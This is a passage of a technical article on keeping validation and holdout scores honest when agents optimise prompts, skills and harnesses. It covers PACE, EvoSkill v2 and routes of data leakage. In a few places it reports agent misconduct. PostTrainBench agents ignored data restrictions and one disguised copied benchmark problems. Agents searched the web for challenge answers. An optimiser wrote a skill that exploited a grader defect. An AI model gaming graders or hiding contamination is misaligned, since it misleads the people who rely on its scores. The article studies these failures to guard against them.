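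Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout set instead. In the terms used here it is a validation set, because its results guide later choices. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls what the analyst learns from it:

1. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the average training score with the average score on the protected set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, which the algorithm blurs with random noise, it returns only the training score. The analyst learns that the two scores are close and nothing more.
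3. If the difference is larger, the algorithm returns the protected score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

This allows a very large number of queries as long as few candidates overfit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted candidates the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the protected set. In the experiment with random variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result with 10,000 protected examples.

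Agent developers rarely have that many tasks, and the formal guarantee needs far more. For 100 candidates, a budget of 10 and a margin of 10 points, the constants in the published theorem require about 14 million protected examples for 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for practical use, and their own experiment used less noise than the theorem requires.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. With a margin of 10 points, an entrant can improve only about ten times, however many submissions they make, so they learn little about the hidden answers.

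The Ladder also needs many validation tasks. For 100 candidates and a margin of 10 points, Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 5,200 to keep the displayed score within 20 points of the best candidate's true score with 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks. SkillOpt's gate resembles a Ladder with a margin of one task.

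Blum and Hardt also describe a version that calculates the margin from the data. It compares two submissions answer by answer and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the differences. A candidate with no real improvement would pass this test about 15% of the time. They call this version mainly heuristic, since it doesn't correct for repeated tests or for candidates that depend on earlier results.

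### Betting on the tasks where results differ

PACE also compares the candidate and the incumbent task by task. It runs both on the same validation tasks and discards ties, where both pass or both fail. Each remaining task is a win if only the candidate passed and a loss if only the incumbent did. Wang and colleagues also pair results in their *SAGE* rule, and they test each proposed edit separately.

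If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each remaining task is at most as likely to be a win as a loss. PACE treats this as a betting game. It starts with a wealth E of 1 and stakes half its wealth on a win each time. With w = 1 for a win and w = 0 for a loss, the update is

E ← E × (1 + 0.5 × (2w − 1)),

which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

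The threshold of 20 limits the chance of accepting a useless candidate to 5%, for the following reason. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, the average wealth after the next bet is

½ × 1.5E + ½ × 0.5E = E.

The bet is fair, so average wealth stays at 1 however many bets PACE makes and whenever it stops. For a worse candidate, the average falls. Wealth can never be negative, so if more than one in 20 useless candidates reached a wealth of 20, they alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. This result is called Ville's inequality. In general, a threshold of 1/α limits the chance of accepting a useless candidate to α.

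The limit holds even though PACE checks the wealth after every task and can stop as soon as the result is favourable. If an analyst checks an ordinary 5% test after each task and stops at the first significant result, the real error rate is higher than 5%. PACE keeps to the limit by requiring more evidence. An ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of tasks can accept a candidate after five wins and no losses, but PACE needs eight wins and no losses.

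| Losses so far | Wins needed | Wealth at acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 20.5 |

For example, seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷ = 17.1, which is not enough, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which is. If the candidate loses one of the early tasks, nine wins bring the wealth to only 19.2, so it needs a tenth. On average, it takes about 1.7 additional wins to offset each loss.

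### Experiments with small models

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In each round, another language model proposed one change to their prompt. The gate used 40 validation tasks throughout. ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on an audit set of 120 tasks that the gate never used, and counted the acceptance as false if accuracy on that set did not rise and as harmful if it fell.

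In the first setting, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it would bring a large, known gain. In the second, no large gain was available, and the models gave varying answers to the same question, as deployed models usually do. ZayxShawn ran the first setting five times per model and the second three times. The table shows averages per run, with changes in audit accuracy in percentage points.

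| Setting and model | Acceptances, usual rule | Share false | Change, usual rule | Acceptances, PACE | Change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Known gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No real gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No real gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No real gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the first setting, PACE accepted the one real improvement in every run and no other change. It ran about 18% fewer validation attempts than the usual rule because it could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough. The smallest model could not solve these problems even without the harmful instruction, so ZayxShawn left that model out.

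The 20-point difference in final accuracy for the 3B model is uncertain, because the usual rule's results varied by 30 points between runs. Some runs accepted a harmful edit, and others did about as well as PACE. ZayxShawn therefore presents the benefit as reliability rather than a higher average.

The usual rule did worst in the second setting, where it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, most of which brought no improvement. With the smallest model, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted about one edit in three runs with each of the two smaller models. This shows that PACE rarely accepts edits because of noise, but a rule that rejected every edit would have done as well here. Tests on a second mathematics benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions showed a similar pattern.

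A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well as PACE. It also made no false acceptances in the first setting and accepted fewer than one edit per run in the second. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing results task by task and requiring real evidence. ZayxShawn argues that the betting test works better when the number of validation tasks or the error limit changes. In trials with 20 to 80 tasks and error limits from 1% to 10%, PACE accepted the real improvement every time. But these trials used the 57-point gain, which would produce eight wins in about 14 tasks, and the published table has no figures for the fixed-size test.

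ZayxShawn, an independent researcher working alone, tested PACE on one family of small models, with one model that proposed edits and one purpose-built loop that changed only prompts. PACE needs only paired results, so developers could also use it for skills or harnesses, but these experiments don't show how well it would work there.

### What the 5% limit leaves out

The limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If 100 useless candidates each had a 5% chance of acceptance, the loop would accept five of them on average. The actual rate of false acceptances can be much lower with a small validation set, because few tasks produce a win or a loss. If two equally good versions each had a 60% success rate on 40 tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would differ on only about ten tasks, and PACE would accept the useless candidate about 0.5%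 of the time.

The same strictness makes PACE miss real improvements. Under these assumptions, a candidate that raises the success rate from 60% to 70% would pass only about 9% of the time, compared with 88% under the usual rule. PACE would need roughly 200 validation tasks to accept such a candidate 80% of the time. In an experiment where a milder harmful instruction lowered the score by 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points on average and the usual rule recovered all 18, but 17% of the usual rule's acceptances were false. ZayxShawn advises against PACE when a team expects tiny gains and would rather accept a useless edit than miss a good one.

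A team could limit errors over the whole run by giving each new candidate a smaller share of one 5% allowance. For example, the shares 0.05/(1 × 2), 0.05/(2 × 3), 0.05/(3 × 4) and so on never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts. But the 20th candidate would then have to reach a wealth of 8,400, which takes 23 straight wins and is hardly possible when only about ten of 40 tasks produce a win or a loss. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes such a test with shrinking shares, but leaves open whether the limit still holds when the agent bases its proposals on past results.

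PACE has the same difficulty because its proof assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each task. This holds if the tasks played no part in creating the candidate, but after the first round the optimiser may know which earlier edits passed on those tasks. A candidate combining edits that passed by chance could then win more than half of the validation tasks where results differ, even if it is no better on new tasks. ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiments and does not claim a proof for the whole loop.

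Dwork and colleagues' method of counting possible histories gives a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose the optimiser learns only whether earlier candidates passed, and the gate has accepted at most one of the first 19. That leaves 20 possible histories, one with no acceptance and 19 with a single acceptance. The worst-case error for the 20th candidate is 20 times the limit for a single candidate. If that limit is 5%, the worst case is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Bringing it back down to 5% would take a wealth of 400, or 15 straight wins. With the more realistic 0.5% from the example above, the worst case is roughly 10%. A buffer like SkillOpt's, which also reveals how far each score fell, would allow many more histories.

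### A clinical-notes prompt that failed on new cases

A campaign from August 2026 shows how such a test would treat real results. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check medical notes for missing information in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They used GEPA to improve one paragraph of instructions for a model that receives a list of facts from a consultation and decides whether the note contains each one.

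The training set had 45 consultations, the validation set had 20 and the holdout set had 47. All cases from one consultation stayed in the same set. Each case paired a complete note with a copy that lacked one fact. The checker earned a full point for scoring the incomplete copy lower and half a point for a tie.

GEPA found its best prompt in the first of 15 rounds. On the 48 validation cases, the new prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original. It did better on eight cases and worse on three, which gives a p-value of 0.23, so chance could easily explain the gain. On the 131 holdout cases, it scored 2.3 points lower than the original, doing better on eight and worse on 13. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −7.4 to +2.7 points, so a small gain remains possible.

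PACE would almost certainly have rejected this prompt on the validation results. Eight wins and three losses leave a final wealth of

1.5⁸ × 0.5³ = 3.2,

far below 20. The order of the cases matters, however. If the eight wins had come first, the wealth would have reached 25.6 before the first loss, and PACE would have accepted the prompt. Only one of the 165 possible orders of eight wins and three losses has this effect. A team that uses PACE should therefore fix a random order before it sees any results, and should not start again with a different order after a rejection.

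In the same campaign, Fox and colleagues used GEPA to optimise a prompt that judges a whole note at once. The prompt's score rose by 7.3 points on validation cases, with 13 wins and 10 losses, but by only 0.4 points on holdout cases, with 40 wins and 36 losses. A wealth of 0.2 at the end of validation would not have justified accepting the optimised prompt.

Fox and colleagues also counted how many incomplete notes the model flagged when it wrongly flagged no more than 10% of complete ones. On the validation cases, the second prompt flagged 12 of 48 incomplete notes and the original flagged 1, with 11 wins and no losses. By this measure, PACE would have accepted the second prompt after its eighth win, whatever order the cases came in. On the holdout cases, however, the second prompt flagged fewer incomplete notes than the original, 11 of 131 compared with 17.

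The reversal may have happened because the model judged each note once during the search but eight times in the holdout test, where the researchers combined the scores. The original prompt may have benefited more from the repeated judgements. The researchers had also picked the new prompt from nine candidates by its validation results. PACE doesn't account for the change in judging or for this selection, so a team should run both versions in validation exactly as it will use them afterwards.

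Fox and colleagues had decided in advance to save a new prompt only if it beat the original on their main measure in holdout cases, so they saved neither of the new prompts. In an earlier campaign, they used the same cases to give feedback and to decide which prompt to accept, and they saved the winner. That prompt wrongly flagged 9.1% of complete notes during development but 21.9% in later tests.

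Validation can also miss a real improvement, as it did with the earlier prompt. That prompt told the model to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, but the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning and limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. When they later allowed the model to reason, the same prompt's main score on the holdout cases rose from 0.546 to 0.669. No acceptance rule could have detected that gain during the search, because the settings left the model too little room to follow the instructions.

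## How EvoSkill v2 keeps held-out tasks away from the optimiser

PACE's error limit and the holdout scores in the earlier cases mean little if the optimiser has seen the tasks used to judge its work. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a skill optimiser that runs on a machine that never receives any validation or holdout material. The company Sentient Labs released it in October 2026.

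### A locked split and three agents

EvoSkill v2 uses one agent to set up the evaluation, another to attempt the tasks and a third, the optimiser, to write the skills. A run has six steps.

1. The user supplies a dataset, a grader and a short description of the benchmark, which either gives the split or says how to make one.
2. The set-up agent writes a small program that assigns every task to the training, validation or holdout set. It also fills a reference folder with material the optimiser may read. The system freezes the program before the optimiser writes its first skill.
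3. In each epoch, the solving agent attempts every training and validation task three times.
4. The orchestration program, which runs the whole loop, copies the training attempts and their scores to the optimiser's machine. It never copies validation or holdout attempts or scores.
5. The optimiser, a coding agent that keeps one session for the whole run, writes the next set of skills.
6. After the last epoch, the solving agent attempts the holdout tasks with the final skills.

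The optimiser in EvoSkill v2 has no held-out answers to read, even if it ignores its instructions. It has a command line and can open any file on its machine, so telling it not to look at the holdout tasks would work only if it obeyed. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which agents train language models, shows that agents sometimes disobey. Their prompts restricted the data they could use, yet a language model that audited the runs raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. One agent copied benchmark problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

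The set-up agent must not also write the skills, because whoever controls the split can raise the score without improving the skills. Suppose an agent solves 24 of 40 holdout workbooks, or 60%. If it drops eight that it failed, its score becomes 24 out of 32, or 75%, with the same skill. Most optimisers avoid this problem because a person sets the split.

The set-up agent is the one weak point in this isolation, because it can read the whole dataset, including the held-out answers, and only an instruction keeps it from putting them in the reference folder. Huang and colleagues checked the folders by hand and found no held-out answers in them. A team that runs such a system unattended could have a program search the folder for held-out files and task names.

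EvoSkill v2 also has no gate, so it keeps whatever the optimiser writes and tests the skills from the last epoch. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which kept only skills that improved validation performance. In v2, validation scores don't affect the optimisation or the choice of skills, so they are free of selection bias and the validation set works as a second holdout set.

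Huang and colleagues removed the gate because they think noisy scores make it reject good edits. In their runs of two other optimisers with detailed feedback, a difference of two tasks or fewer decided every rejection. In one EvoSkill v2 run, the epoch with the best validation score would have passed 111 of 312 holdout attempts, compared with 126 for the last epoch. In another run, choosing the epoch by validation score would have gained one more passed attempt. Two runs are too few to show whether a gate is worth having.

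### Results on unseen tasks

In the first benchmark, SpreadsheetBench v2, the agent repairs or completes business workbooks. Huang and colleagues used 57 training, 57 validation and 104 holdout tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved them. In the second, τ³-bench banking, the agent answers a simulated bank customer. They used 19 training, 20 validation and 31 holdout tasks, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 solved them. Sonnet 5.5 wrote the skills in all the runs below.

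The table shows the share of holdout attempts that passed, with three attempts per task. SkillBoost, another skill optimiser, starts a new agent session in every round.

| Benchmark and feedback to the optimiser | No skill | SkillBoost | SkillOpt | EvoSkill v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench v2, detailed | 26.0% | 32.4% | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench v2, pass or fail only | 26.0% | 27.2% | 34.3% | 33.7% |
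| τ³-bench banking, detailed | 28.0% | 38.7% | 46.2% | 51.6% |
| τ³-bench banking, pass or fail only | 28.0% | 24.7% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

EvoSkill v2's clearest lead was 7.7 points over SkillOpt on spreadsheets, but its optimiser could open the complete expected workbooks for the training tasks, while SkillOpt's received only the cells that were wrong. The lead disappeared when both optimisers received only a pass or fail result for each attempt.

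The leads are also uncertain. If two versions' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 7.7-point lead is about 1.7 standard errors, and the 5.4-point lead on banking is less than one. Each optimiser ran only once in each setting. Nobody ran EvoSkill v2 without isolating the held-out tasks, so the results don't show how much score inflation the isolation prevented.

The spreadsheet run with detailed feedback shows why training scores are no substitute for held-out ones. The skills from the optimiser's second turn raised success on training tasks by 48 to 57 points, but on validation tasks by only 8 to 16. These are ranges because the published counts don't allow exact figures. Two of the four final skills cover three folders of templates that occur only in the training set. If a random split had put other tasks from those folders in the holdout set, these skills would probably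 have raised the holdout score too.

### Eight routes of leakage

Isolating the optimiser's machine blocks only some of the routes by which information can cross between the sets. The table uses the spreadsheet skill to illustrate each route and a safeguard against it, and lists the source of the evidence.

| Route | Example | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading held-out answers | The optimiser opens a holdout task's expected workbook and copies its totals into the skill | Keep held-out files and scores off the optimiser's machine | Prompt optimisation, and agents that train models |
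| Changing which tasks count | The optimiser drops workbooks that the agent fails | Lock the split before writing the first candidate | Inferred, with no reported case |
| Near-duplicates or shared topics | A training and a holdout workbook are the same report with different dates | Compare meaning as well as wording, and keep each topic in one set | Machine learning generally |
| Several tasks from one source | Ten tasks about one workbook fall into different sets | Split by source | Machine learning generally |
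| Solutions online or in the model's memory | The agent finds the benchmark's answer file on the web | Block the network, audit the logs, and use new or private tasks | Agent evaluations for online answers, machine learning generally for memory |
| Generated data that resemble held-out tasks | A model writes a training task that restates a holdout task | Compare every generated task with the held-out ones | Machine learning generally |
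| Developers who react to holdout scores | The team sees a low holdout score, changes the edit cap and tries again | Use a new holdout set after each change | Machine learning generally, with a possible case in SkillOpt |
| Reporting the best of several holdout results | The team runs the loop five times and publishes the highest score | Publish every run, or choose by validation score | Automated research systems |

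Mitra and Mahmud's experiment on hearsay questions showed how much a score can be inflated by reading the held-out tasks. Answers can also reach the agent through stored solutions. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and keeps a library of past solutions. Even if no task appears in two sets, a stored solution to a training task can reveal the answer to a similar task in another set. Before the agent starts a task, the system therefore shows it only the names of the functions in a stored solution, without their order or settings. It also removes details that identify the task, and it adds nothing from validation tasks to the library.

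*HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate gate agent to check the text that the optimiser writes. The agent rejects edits that copy failed questions and their answers too closely into the harness, or that add too many worked examples.

A team can also accidentally change which tasks count. In the ALFWorld comparison of split sizes, a larger validation set left fewer tasks for the final test, so the versions were scored on different holdout sets. Rescoring every version on the tasks common to all the holdout sets fixes this. Wang and colleagues describe this fix but may not have applied it throughout.

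In a review of earlier research, *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for identical text can miss paraphrases and near-duplicates. It also cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found that samples from one source on both sides of a split were among the most common kinds of leakage in the fields they studied. In SpreadsheetBench v2, one debugging project has ten tasks with the same expected workbook, so a training answer could also be a holdout answer. Huang and colleagues kept tasks together if they shared a workbook, a family of formulas or a template folder, much as Lumer and colleagues did with news topics. This grouping leaves less independent evidence, because ten tasks about one workbook are a weaker test of performance on new workbooks than ten unrelated tasks would be.

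### Answers online and in the model's memory

Agents with web access can come across benchmark material without looking for it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity: a search result may reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, a page may contain the passage on which the question is based, or a page may contain the answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found agents searching the internet for solutions to security challenges, and estimates that such cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark.

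Huang and colleagues disabled web search and blocked every network connection except the one to the model. This isn't possible when the agent needs the web for its work. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test in which agents build small, cheap solutions to a task, blocked addresses known to expose the test answers or models trained on them. Because such a list can never be complete, another agent also audited all 60 runs.

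With the network blocked, a model can still use what it learned in training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that even paraphrased or translated test questions in the training data can inflate a model's scores. If the agent remembers an answer, its scores rise both with and without the skill, which leaves less room for a measured gain. If the optimiser remembers answers and writes them into the skill, the measured gain is inflated. Tasks written after the models' training, or never published, avoid both problems.

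### Leakage through the developers

Isolating the optimiser does not stop its developers from learning from the holdout set. If they change the method because of a holdout score, the set becomes a validation set, as may have happened with SkillOpt.

EvoSkill v2's developers face the same risk. Huang and colleagues compared the last epoch's skills with an earlier epoch's on the holdout tasks, and used the result to defend their decision not to use a gate. That is a reasonable way to analyse a finished run, but if the result also guides the design of the next version, that version will need new holdout tasks.

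Publishing the best of several runs adds selection bias to the holdout score. Suppose five runs produce equally good skills, each with a true success rate of 40%, and the team scores each once on the same 104 tasks. If any two skills' results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average, which is half of EvoSkill v2's largest lead. Searching and reporting on the same tasks is worse, because every choice made during the search can inflate the reported score.

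Readers can rarely detect this from a paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could spot such faults in the work of automated research systems. Given only the finished paper, the model correctly judged whether data had leaked 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 80% of the time. For selective reporting of the best test results, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. Publishing the log of every holdout run is therefore a useful safeguard, although even with the logs the model missed about a third of the cases of selective reporting.

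### Auditing generated training data

Some optimisers write new training tasks during the search. One is Forge, released in September 2026 and presented in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026). When the best validation score stops improving, Forge groups past failures by cause and generates tasks that test the same weakness in new situations. A second agent checks each task before Forge adds it to the training set. The validation and holdout sets stay fixed, and Forge never generates new tasks from them.

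A generated task can still resemble a held-out one by coincidence, or because the model has memorised the benchmark. Yuan and Qian therefore used GPT-5.5 to compare every generated example with the validation and holdout sets, then had people inspect a random 10% of the examples. Neither check found a match.

The human stage covers too few examples to show that matches are rare. Forge added 234 generated examples on the four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian give counts. If people inspected 23 of those and found no matches, up to about 12% of the examples could still be matches, at 95% confidence. Most of the assurance therefore comes from GPT-5.5, which also drove the optimisation.

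The audit also counted an example as a match only if it was the same question in other words, not if it shared a topic or a line of reasoning. For one benchmark, Forge's generator searches the same index of Wikipedia as the agent it is training. It could write a training question from an article that also supplies a holdout question, and the audit would not count this as a match. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a broader test, in which a judge model reads one training sample and one benchmark question and decides whether having seen the sample would give an unfair advantage.

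One of Yuan and Qian's experiments suggests that overlap with holdout tasks is not the main source of Forge's gains. Searching for prompts with the original training data raised the average holdout score on eight benchmarks from 55.7% to 64.2%. Adding tasks generated from randomly chosen training examples lowered the score to 62.4%, whereas the full method raised it to 72.2%. If chance resemblance to holdout tasks explained the gains, the tasks generated from random examples should have helped too.

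### Tests that an agent builds for itself

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets the optimiser see the tasks but not the true tests. It is designed for users who have a task but no grader. The agent reads the task and its files, searches the web for documentation, and writes up to four skills. A separate model session then writes tests based on facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. That session sees the agent's output but not its reasoning or code. The agent revises the skills up to three times to pass these tests. The true tests are used only after that, to score the result.

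The true tests sit outside the container in which the agents work. A filter also removes the benchmark's name from every web query, but it does not block pages that contain a task's source material. Yan and colleagues say that the loop never consults the true tests, but their own audit mentions that the system uses a single pass-or-fail result from them when it asks for deeper tests. That result can show that the system's own tests were too easy, although it cannot reveal an answer.

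OpenSkill's skills raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench from 25.5% to 43.6%. OpenSkill writes new skills for each task and scores them on that task, so this gain doesn't show how well the skills would work on other tasks.

The self-built tests are only a rough substitute for the true ones. The two gave the same result on 60.7% of 84 tasks, while always predicting failure would have matched the true result on 51.2%. Of the 58 tasks that passed the self-built tests, 25 failed the true ones. In 12 of those 25, the output passed most of the true tests.

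The agent can also overfit to tests it writes itself. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, it scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9% with a limit of five and 78.0% with a limit of ten. It scored 81.6% with no skill. The differences are small, but they fit the expectation that repeated revision against a fixed set of tests eventually stops helping.

### When the grader is wrong

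An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 raised its score by exploiting a defect in SpreadsheetBench v2's grader. A workbook stores each formula and the value the spreadsheet program last calculated for it. The grader compared these stored values with the expected ones without recalculating the formulas. The optimiser wrote a skill that told the agent to repair the text of a formula but never to recalculate the workbook. A workbook could then pass because of its old stored values, even if the repaired formulas would not have produced them.

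Separating the tasks cannot prevent this, because the same grader scores all three sets. A skill's average score on the holdout tasks is a fair estimate of the average score the grader would give it on new tasks. It is a fair estimate of the score the skill deserves only if the grader measures exactly what the user wants. If a defect in the grader lets an agent pass an extra 20% of all tasks, the training, validation and holdout scores all rise by 20 points, and a larger holdout set only measures the false gain more precisely. PACE would also accept such a skill, because it keeps winning tasks under the same grader.

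Overfitting usually appears as a gap between training and holdout scores. A shortcut that works on every task leaves no gap, so a team has to look for it by other means, such as reading a sample of successful attempts or scoring the final skill with a second grader that works differently from the one used in the search. EvoSkill v2 now hides the grader's code, which makes a defect in the grader harder for the optimiser to find, but the optimiser can still learn from the training scores which behaviour scores well.

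Huang and colleagues advise checking the grader before the run, and they cite the defect as one reason the user should supply the grader rather than have an agent write it. Their corrected grader opens each workbook in LibreOffice and recalculates every formula before comparing the values. The recalculation also showed that some of the benchmark's expected workbooks contained stored values that their own formulas did not reproduce. The researchers removed the affected tasks and other unusable ones, which left 218 of the original 297.

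## What Terminal-Bench scores show when the same tasks serve search and reporting

EvoSkill v2 sets its holdout tasks aside before the search begins, but two well-known systems from spring 2026 had none in their main coding experiment. They searched on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the command-line benchmark on which Shang, Xu and colleagues built their skill library, and reported the final score on the same 89.

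Both systems perform harness evolution, in which the model stays fixed while another agent repeatedly rewrites the program around it, including the system prompt, tools, memory and control code. The loop is the same as for skills, but a harness can enforce rules in code as well as include them in instructions. For example, it can prevent the agent from finishing until the required output file exists.

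### What the two systems searched on and reported

The first system keeps the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate in a folder. A coding agent chooses what to read there and writes new harnesses, about 60 in a typical run. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the system in three areas and, in two of them, kept the search tasks separate from those used for reporting. For text classification, they ran the test sets only at the end, and the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. For mathematics, they searched on 250 problems and tested on 200 others. The chosen harness's average accuracy over five models was 4.7 points higher than with no retrieval of solved examples, and 1.3 points higher than with a standard keyword search for them.

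The search and the reported scores used the same Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 76.4%, and Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses from which the search started, scored 74.7%. The difference is one and a half tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the evolved harness scored 37.6% and Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7%.

Lee and colleagues openly state that they used the same tasks for search and reporting, and they defend the choice. They treat the benchmark as a "discovery problem", in which the aim is to find a configuration that does well on a hard public test. They argue that other teams also tune their harnesses on it and that splitting 89 expensive tasks would weaken the search. They checked the evolved harnesses for task-specific text, both by hand and with a pattern search. These checks can find a task's name in the code, but they can easily miss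 a general-sounding rule that helps with only one task.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, AHE. In each round, the agent attempts all 89 tasks at least twice. A second agent summarises the attempts, and a third edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The system checks these predictions in the next round and reverts edits that did not work. The third agent correctly predicted about half of the tasks that were newly solved in a round, but only 11% of those that were broken.

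The starting harness scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench, and the best harness from ten rounds scored 77.0%. Overfitting and selection bias can both inflate this 7.3-point gain, because the optimiser read attempts at the same tasks and the team picked the best round by its score on them.

Lin and colleagues ran two transfer tests. One used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from real software projects. With the harness, the agent used 12% fewer tokens on these new tasks. Its success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to count as a detectable improvement.

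In the other test, Lin and colleagues ran the harness on the same 89 tasks with three other models and with two other reasoning settings of the original model, GPT-5.4. All five scores rose, by 2.3 to 10.1 points. They take this as a sign that the harness contains general engineering experience, but a hint about one of the tasks can help any model that reads it. The evolved memory, which raised the score to 75.3% on its own, contains 12 lessons. One is about cancelling queued jobs, and the benchmark has a task called "cancel-async-tasks".

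### Five attempts with and without evolution

Harness evolution gives an agent many tries at each task, so the agent is more likely to succeed at least once even if the harness never improves. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each of several methods five attempts per task. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

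Parallel sampling runs the unchanged harness five times. Sequential refinement also keeps the harness unchanged, but starts each attempt from a summary of the previous one. Harness evolution runs AHE's loop for five rounds and produces one harness for all tasks. Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task. The table shows average success over the three models when every method could use the benchmark's own tests.

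| Method | Reported single-attempt success | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The two figures for parallel sampling are equal because of how the method picks its answer. It runs the true tests on all five attempts and returns one that passes, so a task counts as solved if any attempt solved it. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in five attempts with probability

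1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If attempts are independent, an agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The blog article *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports a similar increase for a plain agent with Claude Opus 4.6, from 65.9% with one attempt to 85.9% with five.

The 82.0% score therefore measures search on known tasks. The harness is unchanged, so a single attempt at a new task without tests would succeed no more often than before. If the only goal is to pass these 89 tests, the five attempts are better used for sampling.

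Evolution's 69.7% comes from single attempts, while sampling had the best of five, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution produced a worse harness. If any success in five attempts counts for both methods, evolution trails by 3 points. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where evolution scored 64.6% and sampling 74.1%. With GPT-5.4, evolution scored higher, at 89.3% against 87.1%.

Comparing the methods at an equal budget also ignores reuse. A team runs evolution once and can use the harness on every later task, whereas sampling takes five attempts each time. If the harness helped on new tasks, evolution could use less compute over many tasks.

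Wang and colleagues also ran the methods without the tests, so the model had to judge its own attempts, which is closer to ordinary use. Parallel sampling raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while evolution lowered it to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% with its evolved harness.

Even with the tests, evolution gained only 2.1 points on the tasks used for the search. Repeated measurements can differ by that much. With the initial harness, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

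### What happened on 34 separate tasks

Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark into three sets. They evolved a harness on 45 training tasks, used 10 validation tasks to choose the best version, and ran that version twice on the 34 holdout tasks.

| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
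| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so one attempt is worth about 1.5 points. The two changes in the table each amount to roughly one attempt.

A test of this size can detect only large effects. If any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, each model's change has a standard error of about 6 points, and a real gain would have to be about 16 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Averaging over three models reduces the standard error to about 3.4 points at best, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +7. That interval barely excludes an average gain of 7.3 points, the gain in the original AHE experiment, and a gain of 3 or 4 points is well within it.

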